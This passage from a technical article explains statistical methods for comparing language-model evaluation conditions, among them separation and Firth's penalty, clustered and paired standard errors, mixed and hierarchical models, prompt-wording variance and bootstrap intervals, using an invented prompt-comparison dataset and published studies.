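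The same study shows a risk of adding terms one at a time and keeping those that are significant. The type of "if" sentence seemed irrelevant when it entered the regression alone (p = 0.86), because its effects on control and experimental items largely cancelled out. In the final regression, those effects are −0.77 and 2.30, respectively. An evaluator who suspects an interaction should plan to fit it before looking at the separate effects.

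### A temperature interaction in the 2023 Turing test

An early experiment with GPT-4 seemed to show a temperature effect that depended on the prompt. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, had people chat online for up to five minutes and then judge whether their partner, the "witness", was human. Success at passing for human replaces failure as the outcome in the calculations above. Three prompts ran at more than one temperature. The table gives their success rates, with the number of games in brackets.

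| Prompt | T = 0.2 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sardonic_v1 | 29% (35) | 35% (92) | | 31% (446) |
| sardonic_v2 | | | 23% (146) | 24% (90) |
| tiktok_v2 | | | 30% (80) | 50% (854) |

Jones and Bergen concluded that temperature interacted with the prompt and had no consistent effect. The evidence comes almost entirely from tiktok_v2, where the higher temperature added 20 points. The differences for sardonic_v1 could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.7). The two prompts run at both 0.7 and 1.0 had odds ratios of 2.3 and 1.1. Comparing these ratios gives a p-value of about 0.06, which is weak evidence for an interaction.

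The witnesses were not comparable either. Before each game against an AI, the site drew a random number for every AI witness from a distribution based on its wins and losses so far, and the witness with the highest number played. A witness with bad luck in its early games therefore got few chances to recover, so low success rates tend to be underestimates. Jones and Bergen also released witnesses in batches and changed the typing delay and other details during the study.

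People got better at spotting AI with practice, and the mix of new and experienced interrogators differed between witnesses. For the tiktok_v2 witness at temperature 1.0, 709 of 855 games were the interrogator's first, compared with 87 of 446 for sardonic_v1 at 1.0 and 36 of 92 at 0.5. Over all games, sardonic_v1 did slightly better at 0.5 than at 1.0, but in first games it did worse (31% at 0.5 and 43% at 1.0). The apparent direction of the temperature effect therefore depends on whether the comparison includes experienced interrogators, although the first-game samples are small.

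A regression could include a term for the player's experience, but it could not separate the effect of temperature from that of typing delay if every game at one temperature used the old delay and every game at the other used the new one. *Why Does Structured Output Fail? (2026)*, a study of formatting errors in nine language models, had a similar problem because its prompt variants ran after the baseline and on different questions. It draws no conclusion about which prompt works better and recommends a matched, interleaved rerun. Jones and Bergen described their study as exploratory and planned a more controlled one.

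### When a cell has no failures

Variant A never failed at temperature 0.3. The additive model uses data from the other five cells to estimate a failure rate of 0.8% for this one. If the evaluator instead fits the prompt effect at temperature 0.3 alone, variant A's part of the log-likelihood is 50·ln(1 − p), where p is its failure rate. This equals −0.50 at a failure rate of 1%, −0.05 at 0.1% and −0.005 at 0.01%. The fit keeps improving as p approaches zero, so the estimate of b0 goes to minus infinity and the estimate of b2 goes to plus infinity.

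Statisticians call this *separation*, which arises when some combination of the settings perfectly predicts the outcome for at least some runs. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) cites a 1984 proof that a logistic regression has an infinite estimate exactly when the data are separated.

The software must eventually stop searching for the maximum, and it may then print an ordinary-looking estimate. If it stopped when variant A's fitted rate reached one in a billion, the coefficient for variant B would be 18.0 with a standard error of about 4,500, and the Wald p-value would be 0.997. A reader could mistake that p-value for proof that the prompt makes no difference, even though all three failures happened under B. The likelihood-ratio test gives a p-value of 0.04 for the same data, but its chi-squared approximation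 is unreliable here too.

Rusch and colleagues found this pattern in a survey of 659 people about trips to a lake in Texas, in which everyone who had paid the annual fee had visited the lake. The statistics package R reported a coefficient of 15.98 for the fee, with a standard error of 602.91 and a p-value of 0.98, without a warning. Kosmidis and Firth got an estimate of −19.24, with a standard error of 844.97, for a basketball team that had lost all 17 of its games. The Wald test gave no evidence that this team was weaker than one that had won 13 of 17.

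Statistical programs handle separation differently. According to Rusch and colleagues, SAS and SPSS check for fitted probabilities close to 1 and print a warning, though SAS often misses partial separation. Stata drops the variable that causes the separation and the observations it predicts perfectly, then fits the model to the remaining data. At temperature 0.3, Stata would drop the prompt term and all 50 runs of variant A.

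*Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models*, a protocol for a simulation study, recommends looking for an extremely large standard error. This check works for the examples above, but Rusch and colleagues show that it can fail in related models. When they modelled the logarithm of the probability of a trip instead of the log-odds, the fee's coefficient was 0.72 with an unremarkable standard error of 0.08, although the true estimate was infinite. Only fitting warnings revealed the problem. An evaluator with a few categorical settings can more simply tabulate the counts and look for zeros.

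Separation can occur even in large data sets. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets (2023)* reports infinite estimates with about 5.5 million observations. Bonás and colleagues had over 194,000 usable responses, but three of their 30 language models never took a harmful action. Because each language model had its own intercept, those three caused separation, and Bonás and colleagues excluded them from the regression. The exclusion doesn't alter the other coefficients, since a language model that never fails under either prompt carries no information about the odds ratio. But the odds ratio of 11.47 describes only the 27 language models that failed at least once.

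### Firth's method and other remedies

David Firth proposed in 1993 to add a penalty to the log-likelihood l(b):

l*(b) = l(b) + ½ ln |I(b)|

I(b) is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients, and the bars denote its determinant. As any coefficient goes to infinity, the determinant approaches zero and the penalty approaches minus infinity, so the maximum occurs at finite coefficients. Heinze and Schemper conjectured this in 2002 from numerical studies, and Kosmidis and Firth later proved it for every logistic regression whose settings are not redundant.

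In a *saturated* model, where each cell has its own coefficient, the method is equivalent to adding half a failure and half a non-failure to every cell. This is because the determinant is proportional to the product of p(1 − p) over the cells, so the penalty adds ½ ln p + ½ ln(1 − p) for each cell. At temperature 0.3, the counts become 0.5 and 50.5 for variant A and 3.5 and 47.5 for variant B, and the odds ratio is 7.4.

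The odds ratio remains very uncertain. A Wald interval runs from about 0.4 to 150, and an interval based on the penalised likelihood runs from 0.7 to about 1,000. The second is preferable because the likelihood is so lopsided. The estimate of 7.4 depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. Halving the penalty, which adds a quarter of a failure instead of half a failure, gives an odds ratio of 13.8, while doubling it gives 4.3. Rusch and colleagues mention that some statisticians think such corrections do not really solve the problem of inference. That criticism is largely right for a single empty cell, because the data can rule out small odds ratios but not large ones.

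Firth's method does better when most of the data support the model it corrects. In the additive model for all 300 runs, it lowers the prompt's odds ratio from 6.9 to about 6.0 and the temperature coefficient from 2.01 to 1.9. Maximum likelihood tends to exaggerate effects in small samples, and Firth designed the method to reduce that bias. The penalty also pulls fitted rates towards 50%, which matters when failures are rare. Here the fitted rates add up to about 22.2 failures instead of the observed 21. The simulation protocol corrects for this by resetting the intercept after the fit.

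Firth's penalty is also a Bayesian prior, the general form of the Jeffreys prior described earlier for a single failure rate. Other weak priors work the same way. *Evaluation of logistic regression models and effect of covariates for case–control study* describes one by Andrew Gelman and colleagues, a Cauchy distribution with centre 0 and scale 2.5 for each coefficient. It puts half its probability on odds ratios between 1/12 and 12, but its heavy tails allow much larger ones.

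*Exact logistic regression* tests a coefficient without estimating it. It extends Fisher's idea by holding fixed the totals that determine the other coefficients. If temperature enters as three categories, the test fixes the numbers of failures at the three temperatures at 3, 7 and 11 and computes the probability that 18 or more of them came from variant B. Doubling that probability gives a p-value of 0.001. At temperature 0.3 alone, the method is Fisher's test, and it is conservative for the same reason.

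Some researchers remove the variable that causes separation. *BiasTrace (2026)* did this in a study of biased answers by language models, where a label for whether the model's reasoning acknowledged bias almost perfectly predicted the outcome in some of the data. The other coefficients were about the same with and without the label, which is good support for the conclusions about them. Rusch and colleagues advise against removing the variable because it is highly predictive. Removal would be useless in a prompt comparison, where the variable causing separation could be the prompt itself.

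Another option is to collect more runs until a failure appears. *Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?* tested this in simulations and found it adequately precise, but less efficient than applying Firth's method to the original data. If the fitted rate of 0.8% for variant A at temperature 0.3 is right, the first failure would take about 120 more runs on average.

### Choosing a temperature term

The regression above assumes that log-odds change linearly with T. The two-token rule in the previous section suggests using 1/T instead. A third option is to treat the temperatures as unordered categories.

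| Temperature enters as | Coefficients | Likelihood-ratio p-value for temperature | Predicted rate for variant B at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0.02 | 3.7% |
| 1/T | 1 | 0.02 | 0.09% |
| Categories | 2 | 0.07 | none |

The prompt's odds ratio is 6.9 with either T or categories, and the three fits are almost equally good. Their predictions outside the tested range differ widely, and we can't tell from these data which is right. An evaluator who needs the failure rate at temperature 0.1 should run the agent at that temperature.

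A linear term is reasonable when failures change steadily in one direction. Broadwater's failure rates for the Gemma model at temperatures 0, 0.7 and 1.0 are close to a straight line in log-odds, with slopes of 0.32 and 0.40 per unit of temperature in the two intervals. The 1/T scale cannot include temperature 0, because 1/0 is undefined. *HumanStudy-Bench (2026)*, which tests how well AI agents simulate participants in human studies, found a less regular pattern for Gemma 4 26b. Performance on cognition tasks was best at temperatures up to 0.5, several agent designs did best on strategic tasks at 1.0, and social psychology tasks had no consistent optimum. A single slope would hide these differences. With only two temperatures, as in the preliminary regression by Bouleimen and colleagues, treating temperature as linear or as categorical gives the same fit.

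Categorical variables add coefficients quickly, and the number of failures limits how many a regression can support. A common rule of thumb is about ten failures per coefficient, not counting the intercept. Statisticians dispute the exact number, but by this rule the 21 failures support two coefficients, one for temperature and one for the prompt. The saturated model for the six cells needs five. If the additive model's fitted rates were true, about 84% of repeated experiments of this size would have at least one cell without failures, and the saturated model would then be separated.

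Interactions are usually the first terms to cause separation, because they divide the failures most finely. *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation (2026)* describes a survey of 300 people in which a regression with interactions was separated. Merging two of the answer categories did not fix the separation, but removing the interactions did. In the invented data, the additive model with a linear temperature term is about the most complex model that 21 failures can support, and the evaluator should choose it before seeing which cells are empty.

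## Repeated runs, shared items and sampled prompt wordings

The regression and the tests before it treated the 300 runs in the invented data as independent, but those runs cover only ten items, and both variants use the same ten. Repeating items usually makes the naive standard error too small, while sharing them between variants can make it too large. The evaluator has to check the results item by item to see which effect is stronger.

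### What a repeated run is worth

Suppose an evaluator runs each item m times. Each run has variance σ², and any two runs of the same item have correlation ρ, the *intraclass correlation*. The total over one item's runs then has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², where the second term comes from the correlated pairs. Independent runs would give only mσ². The ratio of the two is the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

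Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

The intraclass correlation ρ is also the share of the variance that lies between items. Under variant B, the items' failure rates range from 0% to 47%. The variance between items is about 0.022 and the variance among runs of the same item is about 0.087, so ρ is 0.20. With 15 runs per item, the design effect is 3.8, and the 150 runs carry about as much information as 39 independent ones. Using 39 as the sample size in Wilson's formula widens variant B's interval from 7.7%–18.2% to 5.1%–25.6%. Variant A has an estimated ρ of only 0.04, but three failures are far too few to estimate it well.

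More repeats cannot make up for a small number of items. As m grows, the effective number of runs approaches the number of items divided by ρ. For ten items:

| Intraclass correlation | 5 runs per item | 15 runs per item | 100 runs per item | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 150 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.04 | 43 | 96 | 202 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 39 | 48 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 10.9 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
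| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows describe temperature 0, where repeated runs of an item are nearly identical. Running ten items 100 times each at that temperature produces 1,000 runs but little more information than running each item once.

A small intraclass correlation can also have a large effect when clusters are big. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether a model acting as a judge becomes more likely to answer "no" after a conversation full of "no" answers. The experiment produced 8,387 bias scores from 63 items, about 133 per item. The intraclass correlation for items was only 0.066, but the design effect was almost 10, and Temkit estimated the effective sample size at about 870.

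That calculation ignores clustering by model. The scores came from only 12 models, with about 700 scores each, and the intraclass correlation for models was 0.026. The same formula gives a design effect of about 19 and an effective sample size of about 440. The larger cluster size outweighs the smaller correlation. This second effective sample size matters if the conclusion is meant to cover models that Temkit did not test.

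### Clustered standard errors

A *clustered standard error* accounts for correlation without requiring a separate estimate of ρ. Miller gives the formula for n scores s in clusters c, where s̄ is their mean and SE is the ordinary standard error:

SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)]

The triple sum multiplies the deviations of each pair of scores in the same cluster and adds the products. If scores in a cluster tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

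Miller's clusters are groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage, but the formula works equally well for repeated runs of an item. He compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in ten languages. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures, assuming clusters of equal size.

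| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE / ordinary SE | Design effect | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.09 |

DROP's 9,622 questions therefore provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones, fewer than the 3,498 questions in RACE-H. RACE-H has small clusters and a low correlation within them, so ignoring its passages would do little harm.

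### Pairing removes item difficulty

In the invented data, the clustered standard errors are 5.2 points for variant B and 1.4 for variant A. Combining them as if the variants had used different items gives a standard error of 5.4 points for the difference, nearly double the naive 2.9. But both variants used the same items, and a hard item tends to raise both failure rates. Subtracting one rate from the other within each item removes much of the effect of item difficulty.

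For n items, Miller writes the effect of pairing as

Var(paired difference) = Var(unpaired difference) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)/n

where x_A and x_B are an item's average scores under the two conditions. If the two sets of item scores have equal variances and no run-to-run noise, pairing lowers the variance by a share equal to their correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third for this case, which does not follow from his formula.) His paired and clustered standard error uses the score differences d in place of the scores:

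SE_paired, clustered = (1/n) √[Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄)]

Here n is again the number of scores rather than the number of clusters.

Pairing can more than compensate for clustering if the prompt has the same effect on every item. Suppose the failure rate is 10 points higher under B than under A on each of ten items, rising from 5% to 15% on half of them and from 75% to 85% on the rest. With 15 runs of each item per variant, the naive standard error is 5.7 points, but the real one is 4.0 because the differences in difficulty between items cancel, so the naive test would be too cautious.

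In the invented data the effect varies a lot, so the naive test errs in the other direction. These are the item-level differences:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's failures minus A's, out of 15 runs | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 each |

The ten differences have a mean of 1.5 failures in 15 runs, or 10 points, as before, and a standard deviation of 1.90 failures. Dividing the standard deviation by √10 and then by 15 gives a standard error of 4.0 points, which is smaller than the unpaired standard error of 5.4 but larger than the naive 2.9.

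### Testing the ten differences

The *paired t-test* divides the mean difference by its standard error, which gives 2.50, and compares the result to a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom. The p-value is 0.034 and the 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 19.1 points. The test assumes that the items are a random sample and that the average of ten differences is roughly normal. The second assumption is doubtful here because half the differences are zero.

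With only ten items, the choice between the t and normal distributions affects the result. Miller's formula has no correction for a small number of clusters, so it gives a standard error of 3.8 points rather than 4.0. Using that standard error with the normal distribution, as he suggests for larger evaluations, would lower the p-value to 0.009. The central limit theorem depends on the number of independent clusters, which stays at ten however many times the evaluator repeats each item.

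The *sign-flip test* doesn't assume that the gaps are normally distributed. If the wording makes no difference, each item's gap is equally likely to favour A or B, so the test computes the total for every combination of plus and minus signs. The five zeros stay at zero, which leaves 2⁵ = 32 combinations for the other five items. Only the all-plus and all-minus combinations have a total as far from zero as the observed 15, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Five non-zero gaps can never produce a smaller p-value, however large they are. Six non-zero gaps in the same direction would give 2/64, or 0.031.

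The third test, a Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test stratified by item instead of temperature, compares the variants within each item. If the wording has no effect on any item, each item's failures should be split about evenly between the variants. The total gap is still 7.5 failures, but the variance is 4.30, so the statistic is 13.1 and the p-value is 0.0003.

| Method | Null hypothesis | What it assumes | p-value |
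|---|---|---|---|
| Naive chi-squared | Both variants have the same failure rate | All 300 runs are independent | 0.0007 |
| Stratified by item | The wording has no effect on any of these items | Runs of the same item are independent draws | 0.0003 |
| Paired t-test | The average effect over all such items is zero | Items are a random sample, with a roughly normal mean | 0.034 |
| Sign-flip test | Each item's gap is as likely to favour A as B | Items are independent | 0.0625 |

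The stratified test gives strong evidence that deadline pressure increases failures on at least some of these ten items. The next two rows concern the broader claim that deadline pressure increases failures on average across tasks of this kind. The evidence for this claim is weaker because half of the items showed no change, and another ten items might have included some on which pressure reduced failures.

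Evaluators who run each item once under each prompt can use *McNemar's test*, the simplest member of this family. An item on which both runs succeed or both fail provides no information about which prompt is worse. If b items fail only under B and c fail only under A, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

with one degree of freedom. The exact version treats each of the b + c items as a coin toss. The stratified test reduces to the same formula when there is one run of each item per variant.

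To see how much the overlap affects the p-value, suppose the 3 and 18 failures had come from 150 different items instead of ten. If A's three failures fell on items that also failed under B, then b is 15, c is 0, and the exact p-value is 0.00006. If no item failed under both, b is 18, c is 3, and the p-value is 0.0015. The totals are the same in both cases, so a published table of failure rates is not enough to run McNemar's test. With repeated runs, the evaluator should not pair run 1 under A with run 1 under B and so on, because that gives 150 arbitrary pairs from only ten items.

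### These ten items or items like them

The table above separates two goals that evaluators often confuse. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues present statistical models for both in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's official summary, *New Report*, defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the test's fixed set of questions and *generalized accuracy* as performance across the larger population of similar questions.

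The summary describes results for 22 language models on three benchmarks. The usual interval, computed from the spread of all question scores, was valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark itself but not in the wider population of questions.

For the invented data, the same calculation gives a standard error of the difference of 2.7 points if only these ten items matter, because the individual runs are then the only source of random variation. This is slightly below the naive 2.9. If the items are a sample, the standard error is 4.0 points. A fixed-item interval suits a regression suite that is rerun unchanged after each software update. Most safety claims concern how an agent behaves on untested tasks, so they need the wider interval that treats the items as a sample.

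Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two sources of error *prediction noise*, from the randomness of individual runs, and *data noise*, from the choice of questions. He measured both in paired comparisons of over 100,000 model pairs across many benchmarks and found that prediction noise was typically larger. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the standard error from data noise was usually less than half of that from prediction noise. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where he compared two models over the course of their training from the same starting point, the standard error from data noise was about one sixth as large.

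Repeats stay useful for longer in a paired comparison than the design effect implies, because pairing cancels out item difficulty. Most of the remaining variance may be run-to-run noise, which repeats reduce. In the invented data, a single run of an item under each variant would have a noise variance of 0.106, while the prompt effect varies between items with a variance of only 0.009. Fifteen repeats reduce the noise variance to 0.007, so the choice of items then accounts for more than half of the total. Unlimited repeats would lower the standard error only from 4.0 to 3.0 points.

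Wang calculates that, for models with about 50% accuracy on the coding test HumanEval, an unpaired comparison of single runs needs a gap of 11 points to be significant. Either pairing by item or averaging over repeated runs lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. The gain depends on how similar the two conditions are. Item difficulty should usually be at least as similar between two wordings of a prompt given to the same model as between two different models, so pairing is especially valuable for comparing prompts.

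### Generalised estimating equations

The t-test handles one comparison at a time. Regression can include temperature and other settings, but its standard errors need the same correction for clustering. *Generalised estimating equations* (GEE) fit a logistic regression for the average failure rate, then compute the standard errors from the sum of the residuals within each cluster. The evaluator can make an assumption about how runs are correlated, for example equally for every pair. With enough clusters, the standard errors are valid even if this assumption is wrong.

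Ten clusters are too few for GEE. With the prompt as the only term, GEE gives the usual odds ratio of 6.7 for the invented data. Its standard error for the log odds ratio is 0.33, about half the naive 0.64, so the 95% interval is 3.5 to 12.9 instead of 1.9 to 23.

This apparent gain in precision cannot be real. The randomness of individual runs alone produces a standard error of about 0.62, mainly because variant A has only three failures. GEE's standard error is too small because those failures came from two items that also had the most failures under B, so the errors happened to cancel. At least about 40 clusters are commonly recommended, and rare failures can require more.

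### Mixed-effects logistic regression

A mixed-effects model gives each item its own baseline. For item i, the simplest version is

logit(p_i) = b0 + b1·T + b2·M + u_i

where T and M are temperature and prompt as before, and u_i is a *random intercept*, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Items with a high u_i fail more often under every setting. The software estimates σ along with the other coefficients. It doesn't estimate each item's baseline freely, which would make it infinite for items 6 to 10.

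Here b2 is the log odds ratio for a given item, whereas GEE estimates the odds ratio between average failure rates. As the previous section showed with easy and hard items, averaging over different baselines brings the odds ratio closer to 1. *Conditional logistic regression*, which holds each item's total number of failures fixed, estimates the item-specific odds ratio without assuming a normal distribution. For the invented data, it gives 8.4, with an interval from 2.3 to 31, compared with 6.7 for the averages.

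The gap can be much larger when failures are more common. Suppose σ is 2 and the median item fails 2.9% of the time under A. The average rate under A is then 9.5%, because a few items fail very often. If the prompt multiplies every item's odds by 8.4, the average rate rises to 30%, and the odds ratio between the two averages is only 4.1. An evaluator who estimates the failure rate under A from a mixed model by setting u_i to zero gets the median item's 2.9%, which would badly understate how many failures to expect in deployment. Averaging the model's predictions over the distribution of u_i gives the correct rate.

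A random intercept also assumes that the prompt has the same odds ratio for every item. The invented data are consistent with this, even though the effect varies widely in percentage points. Given each item's total, an odds ratio of 8.4 predicts 7.5, 5.2, 2.6, 1.8 and 0.9 failures under B for items 1 to 5, and the observed counts were 7, 5, 3, 2 and 1.

If the evaluator assumes a constant odds ratio across items, the evidence for a prompt effect on new items is nearly as strong as in the stratified test. Adding a *random slope*, a separate prompt effect for each item, relaxes this assumption and usually widens the interval. But ten items with 21 failures are too little data to show whether the random slope is needed. An evaluator who has no reason to trust a constant odds ratio should keep the paired t-test or the sign-flip test as the main result.

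According to NIST's summary, mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, with narrower intervals, but required more assumptions. They also estimate how much results vary between questions and between repeated runs of the same question. The 22 language models averaged about 83% on two groups of reasoning tasks, one about small tables and one about logical fallacies. Their answers to a repeated question were more consistent on the table tasks than on the fallacy tasks, but the table questions differed more from each other. Repeated runs would therefore be more useful for the fallacy tasks.

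### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute built a Bayesian version of these models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes their software package for data with several levels, such as runs within items and items within subject areas. The models use *partial pooling*, which moves each item's estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when the item has few runs.

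In one example, Luettgau and colleagues used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, and ran each model ten times on each task. On most tasks the agents either passed every time or failed every time. An ordinary binomial regression fits such data badly, so they used a *beta-binomial* model, in which each task has its own success rate, drawn from a Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ) distribution. Here p is the average rate and φ controls how similar the tasks' rates are. The intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + φ), so when φ is small, repeats of the same task nearly always give the same result.

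For variant B, a correlation of 0.20 corresponds to φ = 4 and a Beta(0.48, 3.52) distribution. Item 1 failed in 7 of 15 runs, and partial pooling lowers its estimated failure rate from 47% to 39%. It raises the estimate for each of the five items with no failures from 0% to 2.5%. The pooled estimates are more sensible predictions for the next run than the raw rates, especially for the items that have not failed yet.

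Luettgau and colleagues also argue that conventional methods are overconfident, but one of their comparisons doesn't support this. They note that ordinary standard errors for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were much narrower than the 95% intervals from their hierarchical Bayesian model. However, any 95% interval is about twice as wide as a standard error bar, which covers one standard error on each side. For 1,257 coding items with a score of 47%, the ordinary 95% interval is 44% to 50%, almost identical to their Bayesian interval of 44% to 49%. The hierarchical model made little difference there because the data set was large and used only one run per item.

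Sparse agent data are a better test of the method. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper, compares it with three alternatives, including the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters. The method's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's. Stability is useful but does not guarantee accuracy, because a strong prior can also keep an estimate from changing.

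### Are the wordings themselves a sample?

So far variants A and B have been two specific texts. If a company will deploy the agent with exactly one of them, no other wording matters. But an evaluator who concludes that "deadline pressure causes failures" is making a claim about many possible prompts, and each condition contains only one. The failures might be caused by the phrase "by 5 p.m." in variant B rather than by deadlines in general.

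To support the broader claim, the evaluator needs several neutral wordings and several with a deadline. Suppose equivalent wordings of the same instruction differ in their true failure rates with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one wording per condition, this adds a standard error of 4.2 points to the difference, raising the total from 4.0 to 5.8. A gap of 10 points would no longer be significant. Using five wordings per condition, with the same ten items and the same total number of runs, would lower the standard error to about 4.4 if the wordings affected all items equally. More runs of the original two prompts would not reduce the added error.

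Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, extends this reasoning to every stage of an evaluation. His model writes each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + item + wording + temperature + model + two-way interactions + cell error + run noise

The "model" term can be the model under test or the judge. Items and wordings are random effects because the evaluator wants to generalise to other items and wordings that could have been sampled. The wordings must be interchangeable, with the same task, answer format and reasoning level. Variants A and B in the invented data are not interchangeable, because they differ in the deadline, which is what the experiment tests. They should be fixed effects, with alternative wordings of each variant as random effects nested within it.

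In a simplified form that leaves out most interactions, the variance of the average score from N items, V wordings, M judges and R repeats is

σ²_item/N + σ²_wording/V + σ²_judge/M + σ²_item×judge/(NM) + σ²_run/(NVMR)

Adding items reduces the first term but leaves the wording and judge terms unchanged. A naive interval therefore narrows around the result for one setup, which stays just as far from the average over all setups. In a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, Messing found that naive 95% intervals had reasonable coverage at 100 matches but covered the target only 78% of the time at 2,000.

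In his safety application, three judge models rated 141 responses from four models to prompts from the AILuminate benchmark. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, disagreements between judges about particular items for 16.7%, and interactions between judge and wording for 12.4%. Wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. Across this application and one on political ideology, naive standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

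The wordings in the safety application were instructions to the judges, so the result doesn't show whether the wording of an agent's own instructions matters. Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, is more relevant to that question because the prompts went to the models under test and there was no judge. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and the terms involving wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which led to many cut-off responses. Messing excluded it because it broke his rule about answer formats. Including it and counting those responses as wrong would have raised the wording terms' share of the variance to 70%. The estimated importance of wording depends heavily on which wordings the evaluator considers equivalent.

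### When the panel is fixed

Messing calls the judges fixed because evaluators choose them deliberately, but his variance formula divides the judge variance by M as if the judges were a random sample. The resulting interval includes uncertainty from judges the evaluator never intends to use. It is too wide for estimating the average verdict of this particular panel, and Messing reports coverage of 99% to 100% instead of 95%. In that case, he recommends holding the judges and wordings fixed and letting only the items vary.

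Three judges are also too few to estimate reliably how much judges differ in general. If judge effects are normally distributed, a 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three values runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. Messing found that the judges' combined share of the variance stayed between 68% and 83% when he left out any one of them. This is reassuring about his panel, but it cannot show how a wider selection of judges would behave.

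The same limitation applies to temperature. Messing treats it as a fixed effect and compares it to a dose, which the experimenter sets rather than draws from a population. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), which compared language models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour, instead used mixed models with random intercepts for both prompt and temperature. The study ran each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures three times.

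In that study temperature was a source of unwanted variation, and a random intercept is an understandable way to adjust for it. But with only three temperatures, the estimate of their spread is as imprecise as Messing's estimate for three judges. The model also ignores the order of the temperatures and gives no coefficient for the effect of raising the temperature. To test whether failures increase between 0.3 and 1.0, an evaluator needs to include temperature as a fixed effect and items, and wordings where relevant, as random effects.

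## Bootstrap intervals for differences between conditions

The standard errors in the previous section each come from a formula derived for a particular estimate. The *bootstrap*, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, replaces the formula with simulation. It uses the observed data as a stand-in for the population and measures how much the estimate varies across new data sets drawn from them. The usual version, the *percentile bootstrap*, has three steps:

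1. Draw a resample of the same size as the data, with replacement, so that some observations appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recompute the statistic on the resample, for example variant B's failure rate minus variant A's.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the 95% interval.

More resamples make the percentiles more precise but add no data, as *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) points out about its own 10,000 resamples. Too few resamples can still shift an interval's limit. In the invented data, the lower limit for the difference is 3.3 points, but an evaluator who draws only 1,000 resamples will get 2.7 points about a third of the time.

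### What to draw

Resampling should match how the data were collected. If the runs are independent, the evaluator resamples individual runs. If several runs share an item, the *cluster bootstrap* draws whole items and keeps all the runs of each, while the *hierarchical bootstrap* draws items and then resamples runs within each one. When comparing two conditions, each drawn item should contribute runs from both, so that its difficulty affects both rates.

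| What the evaluator draws | 95% interval for B minus A |
|---|---|
| Single runs within each variant | 4.7 to 16.0 points |
| Whole items, both variants together | 3.3 to 18.0 points |
| Items, then runs within each item | about 2 to 20 points |
| No resampling (paired t interval) | 0.9 to 19.1 points |

Resampling individual runs repeats the mistake of treating all 300 runs as independent. How much this narrows the intervals varies between studies. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) tested each model five times on each of 15 tasks and found that intervals from resampling whole tasks were typically about 1.5 times as wide as those computed over single attempts. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compared models on research proposals, keeping related comparisons together widened the intervals by 11% to 27% and left the ranking unchanged.

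Resampling the conditions separately also causes a problem. A question that is hard under one phrasing of a prompt is usually hard under another, and resampling them independently loses this correlation. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) resampled two phrasings independently because the model's responses to them differ. In the invented data, drawing the items separately for each variant would raise the bootstrap standard error from 3.8 to 5.2 points.

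### A simulation with repeated runs

Engineers at the job site Indeed published a simulation of these choices in July 2026. Their simulated model sorted inputs into four categories and was right 70% of the time. They generated 2,000 data sets for each setting, drew 5,000 resamples from each, and counted how often the interval contained 70%. These are the results for 200 inputs, with five runs of each except in the first row:

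| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| One run per input | 96.0% | 12.7 points |
| Draw inputs, then one of the five runs | 100.0% | 12.7 points |
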